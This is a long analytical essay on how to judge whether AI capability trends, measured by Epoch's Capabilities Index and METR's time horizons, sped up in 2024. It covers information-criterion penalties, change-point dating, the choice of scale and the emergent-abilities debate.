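The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. The single line had an AIC of 48.8 and a BIC of 50.4, while the bent line had an AIC of 43.6 and a BIC of 47.0. Raising e to half the difference between two scores gives a penalised likelihood ratio. Epoch gets a ratio of 13.5 to 1 in favour of the bend from AIC, and 5.7 to 1 from BIC.

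Epoch repeated the comparison on 2,000 artificial records, each made by drawing 17 scores at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed. The bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of them and the lower BIC in about 80%. These shares somewhat overstate the support for the bend. Each record contains only about 11 different scores on average, but both criteria are calculated as if it had 17 separate observations, so they penalize the more flexible curve too little.

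Resampling also gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope, 13 to 18 for the later one, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio between them. The interval for the date of the break runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The data therefore support a speed-up much more strongly than they support April as its date.

There are also only six scores before the bend, and four of them fall within 97 days in the winter of 2021–22, when the frontier went from 104 (DeepMind's Gopher) to 119 (OpenAI's GPT-3.5). Gopher's uncertainty interval is 28 points wide (82 to 110) and Gemini 3 Pro's is only 7, yet least squares gives both scores the same weight. The five oldest scores account for more than three quarters of the squared error left around the bent line. Epoch advises caution about the scores from before 2023.

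### Changing the charge

Epoch published only the AIC and BIC above. The variations below are new arithmetic on its 17 scores.

In a least-squares fit, each criterion is the sum of a penalty and a misfit term, n ln(S/n), where n is the number of data points and S is the sum of squared errors. The bend cuts S from 237 to 138, which lowers the misfit term by 9.2, from 44.8 to 35.6. This reduction is the same under every criterion, so the criteria differ only in how much they penalize the bend.

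| How the bend is charged | Charge | Lead of the bent line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, two extra parameters (Epoch) | 4.0 | 5.2 | 13.5 to 1 for the bend |
| Corrected AIC, Epoch's parameter counts | 6.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 to 1 for the bend |
| Corrected AIC, counting the scatter too | 7.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 to 1 for the bend |
| AIC, with the date charged as three parameters | 8.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 to 1 for the bend |
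| BIC, two extra parameters (Epoch) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 to 1 for the bend |
| BIC, three parameters for slope and date together | 8.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 to 1 for the bend |
| BIC, with the date charged as three parameters | 11.3 | −2.1 | 2.9 to 1 for the single line |

The small-sample correction alone removes most of the AIC evidence. Epoch counts two parameters for the line and four for the bend, leaving out the size of the scatter. Adding that parameter to both models doesn't change the gap between them in plain AIC or BIC, but it does in corrected AIC, where the penalty grows faster than the parameter count.

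The last row reverses the result, so it matters whether a date should count as three parameters. For a jump, there is a good argument that it should. Moving the date of a jump past a record score puts that score on the other side of the jump, so the fit changes abruptly. A search over dates then picks the best of many noisy alternatives, which fits more of the noise than adjusting a slope would. Ninomiya (2015), in *Change-point model selection via AIC*, calculated that in large samples the AIC penalty for each date should be 6 instead of 2, the same as for three ordinary parameters. Hall, Osborn and Sakkas, in *Inference on structural breaks using information criteria*, also propose counting each break date as three parameters in ordinary linear regression. In their simulations, a BIC modified in this way was among the criteria that performed well overall.

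Epoch's line is continuous, however, so moving its bend by a week changes the fitted curve only slightly. If the bend is real and large compared with the noise, its date behaves much like any other parameter, and it is reasonable for Epoch to count it as one.

This reasoning assumes that the trend bends. If the slope never changed, the date of the bend has no meaning, because every date gives the same straight line. Statisticians call this the Davies problem. The usual theory behind parameter counts doesn't apply, and a search through 5,000 dates will pick the one where the noise looks most like a bend. Neighbouring dates give nearly the same curve, so the search has fewer than 5,000 separate chances to mistake noise for a bend, but still more than one.

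Epidemiologists have long used this same model. The US National Cancer Institute distributes a program called Joinpoint, which fits continuous lines with bends to cancer statistics. According to the institute's *Data Dependent Selection (DDS)*, simulations show that plain BIC, which counts each bend as two parameters (one for the slope and one for the date), tends to find too many bends. A stricter version called BIC3 counts each bend as three parameters and performs about as well as a permutation test, a slower method that limits the chance of declaring a bend when there is none. But according to the institute's *How Joinpoint Selects the Final Model*, plain BIC is better at detecting small changes of slope, and an analyst doesn't know in advance whether the change is small. Since version 5.0, the program has by default used a weighted average of the two, which under the institute's formula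 counts each bend as between two and three parameters, depending on the data.

The Joinpoint range gives the bent line a lead of 0.7 to 3.5 on the ECI. The penalty in the last row of the table was derived for breaks that can be sudden, so for a continuous bend it is best treated as a worst case. With 17 scores, the BIC evidence for Epoch's bend is therefore weak to moderate.

All of these calculations treat the 17 scores as independent, but record scores can't be. Each record has to beat the one before it, and a model that scores too high by luck is more likely to set a record and to keep the next few models from setting one. Some records are also near repeats, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which the dataset places a week apart. If the 17 scores carry as much information as 12 independent ones and the bend reduces the squared error by the same proportion, the misfit falls by 6.5 instead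 of 9.2. With Epoch's counts, the bent line's lead then shrinks to 2.5 in AIC and 1.5 in BIC.

Dropping the four models from before 2023, whose data are unreliable, has a larger effect in the opposite direction. It leaves 13 record scores, starting with GPT-4. With the bend kept at 8 April 2024, the squared error falls from 134 to 29 and the misfit term falls by almost 20. The bent line's BIC is better by more than 9 points even if the date counts as three parameters. Epoch says that leaving out the old models doesn't substantially change its conclusions, and the bend does remain, but the size of the speed-up is less stable. The slope is 2.7 points a year before the bend and 16.2 after it, so the ratio rises from 1.85 to 6. The early slope depends mostly on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which have almost equal scores although Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus nearly a year later.

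### The same test on METR's horizons

METR's first paper on the time horizon noted a faster trend among models from 2024 onwards. An online forum user later tested this by fitting a straight line and a bent line to the logarithm of the horizon, using only record-setting models. The bent line had the lower BIC. The user then deleted a random 20% of the models and refitted both lines, repeating this a few thousand times. The user concluded that the bent line was clearly the better fit.

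Refitting the trend with some AI models deleted shows whether a handful of them produce the result. It can't show how often a straight trend with ordinary noise would look bent, because each reduced dataset keeps most of the same noise. It is more useful for testing how stable the date of the bend is. A commenter with experience of fitting such trends had warned that the date is usually fragile and would probably vary by several months. The middle half of the refitted dates ran from late February to early May 2024, but the earliest 5% fell at the very start of 2023 or before.

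Epoch's own fit to METR's data puts the change in October 2024 and gives a smaller speed-up, of 40%. The two analyses of METR's horizons differ by about six months, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models between those dates. The forum user thought the models' step-by-step reasoning was the most likely cause, but was puzzled that the trend seemed to change months before a model built for it came out. The dates are uncertain enough that this gap isn't very puzzling.

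The ECI and the time horizon may not be independent evidence; *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that a shared measurement artefact could have bent both series.

One commenter argued that BIC was a fairly arbitrary way to express a prior preference between one line and two. The commenter said a rigorous analyst would start with explicit odds, such as 4 to 1 for the single line, and update them with the marginal likelihoods.

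### A rough Bayesian version

Epoch's figures are enough for a rough attempt at what that commenter had in mind. A fall of 9.2 in the misfit term means the best bent line makes the 17 scores about 100 times (e to the power 4.6) as probable as the best single line. Each of the bent line's two extra parameters, the new slope and the date of the break, then reduces that advantage by an Occam factor.

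Suppose the forecaster thought the new slope could be anywhere from 0 to 30 points a year and the bend could come at any time in the 47 months the records cover. The data narrow the slope to a range of about 5 points a year (13 to 18) and the date to a range of about 17 months. The factor of 100 then falls to 100 × 5/30 × 17/47, or about 6. If the forecaster had allowed slopes from 0 to 100, the factor would be about 2.

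These factors are approximate because they use the widths of 90% intervals in place of a proper integral, but they still bear on the objection to BIC. BIC's ratio of 5.7 happens to match the factor for a forecaster who allowed slopes up to 30, an assumption that isn't visible in the BIC formula. With the commenter's starting odds of 4 to 1 against a bend, a factor of 6 makes the bend a slight favourite at 3 to 2, while a factor of 2 leaves the single line ahead at 2 to 1. A range of 0 to 100 is hard to defend, though, because a slope of 100 would take the index from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's in three months, and few people would have thought that possible beforehand.

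### Splitting by kind of model

A forecaster can sort the models into kinds and fit a line to each instead of searching for a date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits one line to reasoning models and another to the rest, and this did better than the alternatives on three of the paper's four measures. The two lines have four parameters, as many as the bent line, but all four are levels and slopes. Each model's kind is known before anyone looks at its score, so there is no date to search for. The Davies problem doesn't arise either, because if reasoning models are no different, the two lines coincide and every parameter still has a meaning.

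The table below applies this idea and some close variants to the 17 record scores. Epoch published the figures for the steady trend and the April bend. The other figures come from new least-squares fits. In the two rows with a fixed date, the date is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, and it isn't counted as a parameter. The last column extends each curve to 3 September 2026.

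| Curve | Parameters | Squared error | AIC | BIC | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 2 | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 159.5 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 180 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 167.6 |
| Bend, date found by search (April 2024) | 4 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 166.5 |
| Bend at the first reasoning models | 3 | 159 | 44.0 | 46.5 | 167.9 |
| Jump at the first reasoning models, same slope | 3 | 161 | 44.2 | 46.7 | 158.1 |
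| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | 4 | 133 | 43.0 | 46.3 | 164.3 |

The four curves with a break are within 0.7 of each other in BIC, which is far too little to choose between them. One of the four has no lasting speed-up, just a single jump of 7 points when reasoning models arrived and a slope of 8.8 points a year throughout. The quadratic fits worse than all four, but it beats the steady trend by adding only one ordinary parameter and no date. Someone who counts Epoch's searched date as three parameters should therefore conclude that the quadratic describes the data better, not that progress was steady.

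The table also suggests why Epoch's search put the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. In September, the line for reasoning models starts well above the line for other models. A continuous line can't jump, so it has to start climbing earlier to reach that level. Fixing the bend at September makes the misfit 2.4 worse but removes the date parameter, which reduces the BIC penalty by 2.8. The April date is therefore poor evidence that the cause came before the reasoning models.

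Splitting models into reasoning and non-reasoning kinds depends on sorting them correctly, and Epoch AI says its own split is "not a perfectly clean dichotomy". Over the same few months, developers gave models more computing power to use when answering and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. For its September 2026 update, Epoch classified every model up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. After February 2025, the split is therefore by date, not by kind. This rule keeps Moonshot's Kimi K2, a non-reasoning model from July 2025, off the non-reasoning line, although it scored 140.6, 3 points above GPT-4.5. Adding it would raise that line's slope only from 6.4 to 7.0 points a year.

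GPT-4 has much more influence on the result. The non-reasoning frontier barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then gained 11 points in the next year. Without GPT-4, the non-reasoning slope is 10.8 points a year, not far below the 14 for reasoning models. Non-reasoning models had apparently sped up too, starting before o1-mini came out. Two straight lines can't show this, so a forecaster who relies on them will probably give reasoning models too much credit for the speedup.

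Choosing the split after seeing the data also calls for a penalty, even though it adds no parameter. Models can be sorted in many ways, such as by developer, by training compute, by whether the weights are public, or by whether they can use tools. If ten such splits would have seemed equally sensible beforehand, a forecaster who tries all ten and reports the best should divide the evidence for it by 10. On the BIC scale, that is a penalty of 4.6 (2 ln 10), more than the 4.1 by which the separate lines beat the steady trend. The penalty doesn't apply to a forecaster who predicted this split in advance.

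The same penalty applies to fixing a bend or a jump at the release of o1-mini, since that release was chosen in hindsight from dozens of others. Testing the curves on scores that arrived after the fits avoids this penalty. The 17 records end in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. Epoch has since refitted the index, but this changed the scores of the 2025 record-setters by little more than a point at most. The steady trend falls 6.5 points short of Astra's score, and the jump without a change of slope falls 8 points short. The other four curves come within 2 points.

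## Whether simplicity depends on the scale

All of these tests took the vertical axis as given. A line that is straight on one axis is curved on another. Someone who prefers a straight line because it is simple has therefore already chosen an axis, and may need to defend that choice as much as the line itself.

### Three straight lines through the same points

Suppose the best AI model has a 50% time horizon of 10 hours one year, 11 hours the next and 12.1 hours the year after. One forecaster plots hours, another plots the logarithm of hours, and a third plots the reciprocal, 1 divided by hours. Each then draws the best-fitting straight line. If an AI agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, its hourly failure rate is 0.69 divided by its 50% horizon, so the third forecaster is in effect plotting the failure rate.

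| Axis | Fitted hours, years 0 to 2 | Hours in year 5 | Hours in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 9.98, 11.03, 12.08 | 15.2 | 20.5 |
| Logarithm of hours | 10.00, 11.00, 12.10 | 16.1 | 25.9 |
| Reciprocal of hours | 10.01, 10.97, 12.12 | 17.7 | 76.4 |

All three lines have two parameters, and none misses a point by more than about two minutes. The third line reaches infinity in year 11.5. The second and third forecasts accelerate when plotted on the first forecaster's axis, and the first and second slow down when plotted on the third forecaster's axis.

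The measures of simplicity defined earlier don't determine which axis to use. The parameter counts are equal, and marginal likelihood and description length depend on a prior or a language that may already favour one axis. For example, a uniform prior over gains in hours per year differs from a uniform prior over doubling rates. The axis also determines which curve a bend is compared with. A forecaster who works with reciprocals would test the 2024 bend against a hyperbola instead of an exponential.

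More data can rule out some scales, as when METR compared an exponential with a straight line on an unlogged scale. Such a comparison is valid on any scale as long as both likelihoods are calculated for the same data in the same units. But 20 noisy scores will usually be consistent with more than one scale.

### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the general problem in the 1950s with an invented colour word. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

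Goodman argued that whether a definition has to mention a date depends on the language one starts from, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial. The word "bleen" is the reverse of "grue" and means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with these two words would need the date to define "green", which means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

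The same trick works on the ECI. An index G could equal the ECI up to 170 and count every further ECI point as two. No model had reached 170 by September 2026, so the two indices agree on every record score up to then. A trend that is a straight line in G has a slope that halves at 170 when plotted in the ECI. Someone used to G would think that the ECI changes its unit at 170 for no reason.

Goodman replied that people should extend "entrenched" terms, meaning those with a history of successful predictions. For AI this would require a measure with a track record, and both the ECI and the time horizon date only from 2025. Cross-entropy loss, an older measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, has a better track record. It has followed predictable curves over more than seven orders of magnitude, as Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large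 Language Models*.

Other philosophers, including W. V. Quine, thought that some groupings are natural, since green things resemble one another and grue things don't. A natural scale of AI capability would need a theory of what capability is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares measuring AI capability today to early thermometry. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers made with them gave different readings, and physicists had to refine theory and measurement together for a long time before they had a real scale of temperature. A reader replied that even the kelvin isn't obviously the right unit for every purpose, because one degree near absolute zero is much harder to gain than one degree at room temperature.

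A simple law can also justify the scale on which it holds. Loss follows such a law, but few people care about loss itself, and nobody knows how to convert it into the abilities they do care about. Choosing whichever axis makes past data look straight is tempting, but it reverses this argument. It uses up some of the data's degrees of freedom, just as choosing a breakpoint by eye does, and a sufficiently elaborate transformation can straighten any rising series. One reader of *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* asked for a counterexample to the rule that lines stay straight even on an axis transformed in a simple way to straighten them. The request is fair for a transformation as simple as a logarithm.

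Finally, the purpose of a forecast can determine its scale. An employer who pays by the hour has a reason to count hours, and an investor has a reason to count dollars. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option, although he doubts they follow capability closely. A trend may also not continue, even if it is measured in a meaningful unit. Another reader observed that if Anthropic's revenue stayed on its trend, it would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

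Most benchmark scores fail all of these tests. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. If a new model's score rises by 20 percentage points, it has solved 60 more problems. That could reflect a real acceleration in mathematical ability or a single new skill that let the model solve 60 similar problems, and the score would be the same either way. The post is less critical of METR's time horizon because its unit is a real quantity, though Lewis has stronger reservations.

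### Where the intervals come from

The ECI's intervals come from its link function, the logistic curve that Epoch's formula uses to convert capability into expected scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 50% is level with it, and one that scores 88% is two units above. The step in capability from 50% to 88% is twice the step from 27% to 50%. With a straight-line link, cut off at 0% and 100%, it would be 1.65 times as large. The benchmark data don't show which link is better. According to Lewis, Epoch's researchers tried both and found that they explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variance.

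Lewis considers this a minor problem because replacing the ECI with each model's rank, which discards the intervals between scores, gives similar results. The correlation between the two measures is about 0.97. This is weak reassurance about acceleration, because a trend can be steady on one scale and accelerate strongly on the other even when the correlation is that high. The numbers from 1 to 20, for example, also have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares.

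He is more worried by the assumption that the curve relating scores to general capability has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched. He sees no reason why this should hold across chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks. Without the assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between them. Gaps calculated with it may not match people's impressions. An early version of the index put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. Epoch's researchers suggested that frequent releases had made the later progress less noticeable, or that the older scores were unreliable.

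The time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, but Lewis found that its logarithm almost exactly follows the raw percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes, with each doubling corresponding to about 6 percentage points. This is because the tasks are spread fairly evenly over a range of nearly 17 doublings, from about one second to somewhat under 30 hours, so a model whose horizon doubles completes about another seventeenth of them. Exponential growth in the horizon is therefore nearly the same observation as a steady rise in the percentage of tasks solved. A METR employee made a similar point in an online discussion after replacing the logistic curve with a crude straight-line fit and still finding an exponential trend.

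Which of the two better describes progress depends on what the hours mean. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty for them, so ability is closer to the logarithm of the horizon. He points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so in minutes this update was a larger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. He finds that absurd, but any quantity that more than doubles between two dates gains more in that time than it had gained before. A company that values AI by the hours of paid work it replaces might accept the conclusion.

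METR's March 2026 note on its modelling choices shows how much the link function affects the horizon itself. The logistic curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very easy task. Real models sometimes do, and these failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. To test this, METR's analyst changed every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

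The analyst also tried about ten other curves. Reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In a test that predicted results on task families left out of the fit, the best performer was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models, which suggests that the standard method adds noise by estimating a slope for each. Other choices had effects of similar size:

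| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR hasn't published | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7.2; most models change by 5 to 10% |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10 to 15% |
| Adjust for noise in the human times | Opus 4.6 falls by perhaps 25 to 40% |

The last adjustment is very uncertain, and the human times are very noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. The results mostly stay inside METR's published intervals, which for recent models often extend a factor of two in each direction.

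These changes mostly lower the estimates for the newest models and leave those for older ones nearly unchanged. A 35% cut is about 0.6 of a doubling, so at one doubling every four months it would move the latest point back by only two and a half months. Even that small shift can matter to forecasters, because the latest points determine whether a curve seems to be steepening.

### Whether newer tests bent the trend

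The ECI and the time horizon both sped up in 2024, and Lewis argues that new tests could have caused both accelerations. The faster period began when the first reasoning models appeared, along with a wave of benchmarks on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the index shifted towards the tasks the new models did best, they would appear to progress faster than on an unchanged set of tests. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are also about 1.5 times as discriminating as older ones, so their scores rise more steeply with capability.

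METR's suite combines 66 very short tasks, each a single step of software work, with 157 longer ones and five long research-engineering tasks. Models' overall scores began to rise faster at about 25%, roughly the point where models had solved the short tasks. A longer task resembles a chain of short steps, so small gains in reliability on each step multiply. If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on 20 independent steps in a row rises from 12% to 36%. Steady progress on single steps could therefore look like a speed-up once models reach the longer tasks.

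Some of the evidence fits. WeirdML, a benchmark with an unusually low slope, shows no bend in 2024. A group of mathematics benchmarks that includes an older, less discriminating one seems to bend less than the full index, although Lewis admits he may be seeing what he wants to see. In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues also found a steeper trend when they used only the longer tasks.

Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI suggests another distortion, because a steadily improving model would cross that range quickly. The frontier crossed most of it between GPT-4 in March 2023 and early 2025. Growth should then have slowed again, but over the following year the longest horizon rose from about 50 minutes to about 12 hours, nearly four doublings. A flat stretch in difficulty can't explain that rise. Lewis's seam could, because he supposes that all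 the longer tasks discriminate more sharply.

His explanation of the ECI has a larger gap. Epoch's formula already gives each benchmark its own slope, so a given rise on a steeper benchmark counts as a smaller gain in capability. If the slopes are right, discrimination alone creates no false speed-up. But they could be wrong, because Epoch's method makes extreme slopes less extreme. Without this adjustment, newer benchmarks come out about twice as discriminating as older ones instead of 1.5 times. If the unadjusted figure is correct, the index overstates recent gains relative to earlier ones by roughly a third. Correcting for that would reduce Epoch's speed-up from 1.85 times to about 1.4, but not eliminate it.

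Older benchmarks may also seem worse at telling models apart only because most of the data comes from recent models, which score close to full marks on them. Lewis concedes that his argument affirms the consequent, since the same pattern would appear if progress really had sped up and the index had measured it correctly. And giving reasoning more weight may be appropriate if reasoning matters more as AI models become more capable.

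A reader asked in the comments what test could settle the question and proposed several refits of the index. The essay's author added others but hadn't run any of them. The table lists the most useful ones, plus a simulation, and the result each hypothesis predicts.

| Refit | If newer tests caused the bend | If progress really sped up |
|---|---|---|
| Score each model only on benchmarks older than it | The later slope falls towards the earlier one | The slopes barely change |
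| Use benchmarks with similar slopes from before and after 2024 | The bend shrinks | The bend remains |
| Calculate time horizons from the longer tasks only | Growth was already fast before 2024 | The bend remains |
| Simulate steady progress and score it on the real mix of benchmarks | A bend as large as Epoch's often appears | Such a bend rarely appears |

The first three discard data, so a bend could disappear just because the estimates became noisier. Their results should therefore include how far the ratio of slopes moved and its interval, as well as whether a bend still passes a test. The simulation keeps all the data and is probably the best place to start.

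The essay predicts that the speed-up will survive a different link function and shrink only slightly when each model is tested on older benchmarks. If that is right, newer tests explain only a small part of the speed-up. According to the essay, the speed-up's disappearance in such a refit would be strong evidence against it, but its survival would not prove it real. Other distortions could indeed remain, but survival should still count against the essay's explanation. For now, the hypothesis is a good reason to be less certain about the size of the 2024 speed-up, but not to conclude that none occurred.

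### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

The dispute over emergent abilities raises the same problem in reverse, because the question is whether a scale turned smooth progress into a jump. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On three-digit addition and similar sums, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Even the largest GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM, a later model of broadly the same type, passed at 540 billion parameters.

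Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates the jump. If a model gets each token (a short piece of text, here a digit) right with probability p, its chance of getting all L of them right is about pᴸ. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 0.2 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 raises the score from 0.03% to 3%, 33% and 77%. The score therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though accuracy on each digit improves steadily.

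"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how the ability is measured. GPT-3's sudden rise in arithmetic became gradual when the paper counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. With many more test questions, the small models scored slightly above chance, which earlier tests had been too coarse to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. The paper also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a sharp enough metric.

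This explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can hide gradual gains, and found that loss improved smoothly on six of their tasks while the scores stayed flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete because multiple-choice tasks, which don't need a long answer, also showed jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) examined two multiple-choice benchmarks using continuous scores, including the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Performance still stayed flat until training loss fell below a threshold, and then improved.

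Du and colleagues changed the horizontal axis from model size to loss. Loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for instance, a 10% fall requires about eight times the compute. A change that looks abrupt when plotted against loss can therefore be gradual when plotted against compute or time.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the statistics. Schaeffer and colleagues partly relied on a formula that divides the total gain by the size of a typical step. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5 on it, below the cutoff for emergence, although the last step is an obvious jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, such as vocabulary use and word length. Changing the scale of one measure wouldn't remove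 a break that appears in all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds when the metric, test items and prompt change, and if someone can identify an underlying mechanism. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

Even when the scoring method creates the jump, the score that jumps can be the one that matters. A bank can't use a sum with four correct digits out of five, and a program that almost runs is still unusable. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute also depends on what a metric shows about mastery of the task. A participant in an online discussion of the mirage paper saw no use in a straight line on an abstract graph without knowing how it related to concrete tasks. Different uses can also require opposite scales. In Lewis's examples,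 an autopilot is useless until it is almost perfect, whereas an AI that makes scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even if it rarely succeeded.

A forecaster can still use the smooth measure to predict the jump. If errors are independent, a model gets a five-digit answer right half the time once its accuracy per digit reaches 87%, and it completes a hundred-step job half the time once its accuracy per step reaches 99.3%. A forecaster can extend the smooth curve to estimate when the model will reach the required accuracy. This requires a smooth measure that is connected to the task and a good estimate of how many steps the task contains. For many important abilities, nobody has found such a measure in advance.

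### Horizons measured against people

METR's standard horizon asks for the same success rate at every task length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI models with METR's human testers instead, since people also fail more often on longer tasks. The new horizon is the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than they are. If the log-odds of success are a + b log₂ t for a model and a′ + b′ log₂ t for people, where t is the task length in minutes, the two curves cross at

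log₂ t = (a′ − a)/(b − b′)

Success rates fall as tasks get longer for both models and people. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 for the human testers, but its success rate fell faster with task length, so people overtook it at about four and a half hours. When the horizon is defined as the task length at which people overtake the model, it doubled every 1.9 months for leading models, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

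The post also argues that growth on this measure is hyperbolic. As a model's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point goes to infinity. An infinite crossing point means that the model is more reliable than people at every length. Corrected AIC gave the hyperbola 99% of the weight against an exponential. For the ordinary 50% horizon, the exponential was slightly ahead, with 55%. These weights exclude GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the post warns that they are sensitive to which models are included. The hyperbolic fit reaches infinity in September 2026.

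Claude Opus 4.5 arrived after most of the analysis was complete, and its result showed how unstable the measure is. Its slope was −0.40 and the human slope was −0.38, which gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. If the gap between the slopes had been twice as wide, with everything else unchanged, the formula would have given the square root of that number of minutes, or about 15 months. If people with better incentives would have succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% implied by METR's data, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would fall to 36 minutes, slightly below that of an older OpenAI model. The projected date when the horizon becomes infinite would move much less, to the end of December 2026.

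The proposal's question of when AI will be more reliable than skilled people is more relevant to human-level performance than when it will reach 50% on month-long tasks, where METR's curve gives its human testers a success rate of only about 3%. But METR thinks those testers had too little incentive to finish the long tasks, so outperforming them is a low bar. The explosive growth also comes largely from dividing by the gap in slopes, which is approaching zero. If that gap narrows by the same amount each year, a chart of the gap shows a straight line to zero and a chart of the crossing point shows explosive growth, though both describe the same progress and the same date of overtaking.

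### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some claims hold on every scale that keeps the models in the same order, provided that any threshold is converted to the new scale. Others depend on how far apart the scale places the models.

| Claim | Survives any order-preserving change? |
|---|---|
| One model is more capable than another | Yes |
| The frontier passed GPT-5's level on a given date | Yes |
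| There is an 80% chance of passing that level by a given date | Yes |
| No model has beaten the record for a year | Yes |
| Next year's median forecast is a given level | Yes |
| Next year's average forecast is a given level | No |
| The frontier is moving faster than it was two years ago | No |
| One release was a bigger jump than another | No |
| The trend is straight, accelerating or levelling off | No |

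A threshold date is therefore meaningful on any scale, but a forecast of that date still depends on the scale the forecaster used to draw the line. For example, the three lines at the start of this section reach 40 hours in years 29, 15 and 9.

A perfectly sharp bend is a partial exception to the last few rows. A smooth change of scale stretches the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same factor, so the bend stays where it is and the ratio of the two slopes doesn't change. Only a scale with a kink at that level can create or remove a sharp bend, and Lewis suspects that METR's suite has such a kink. This helps less with real scores, because forecasters estimate the two slopes from years of data on either side of the bend, and over those years a smooth change of scale can stretch the slopes by different amounts.

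Speeds are also comparable when two developers cover the same range. If one developer's models took six months to climb from GPT-4's level to o1's and another's took a year, the first climbed faster on any scale. The frontier passes each level only once, so this comparison can't show whether the frontier is accelerating.

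## Simple curves and simple causes

A trend that is straight on a sensible scale may still come from a complicated process. One steady driver can produce a smooth curve, but so can dozens of sudden advances that happen to add up to one. Economy of assumptions, which counts causes instead of parameters, may therefore rank forecasts differently from AIC or description length. Many forecasters still expect a good explanation for a jump but none for a smooth trend.

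### The case for smoothness as the default

The case for smooth trends starts with history. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, called massive leaps in technology "historical exceptions". Her example was the first nuclear weapons, which advanced explosives by as much as about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

One reason to expect leaps to be rare is that AI progress comes from many sources, including faster chips, more data, better training methods and many small fixes. If these arrive independently, good and bad luck largely average out. Suppose that all progress consists of equal-sized advances that arrive at random. If one arrives every three years on average, the standard deviation of six years' progress is 71% of its mean. If ten arrive each year on average, it is 13%, and the record would look like a steady trend even though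 each advance was sudden.

A large jump then needs a special cause: a single contribution big enough to stand out from the others. Competitors also have to miss the smaller versions of it, since a partial breakthrough that is already worth money tends to reach the market before the complete version.

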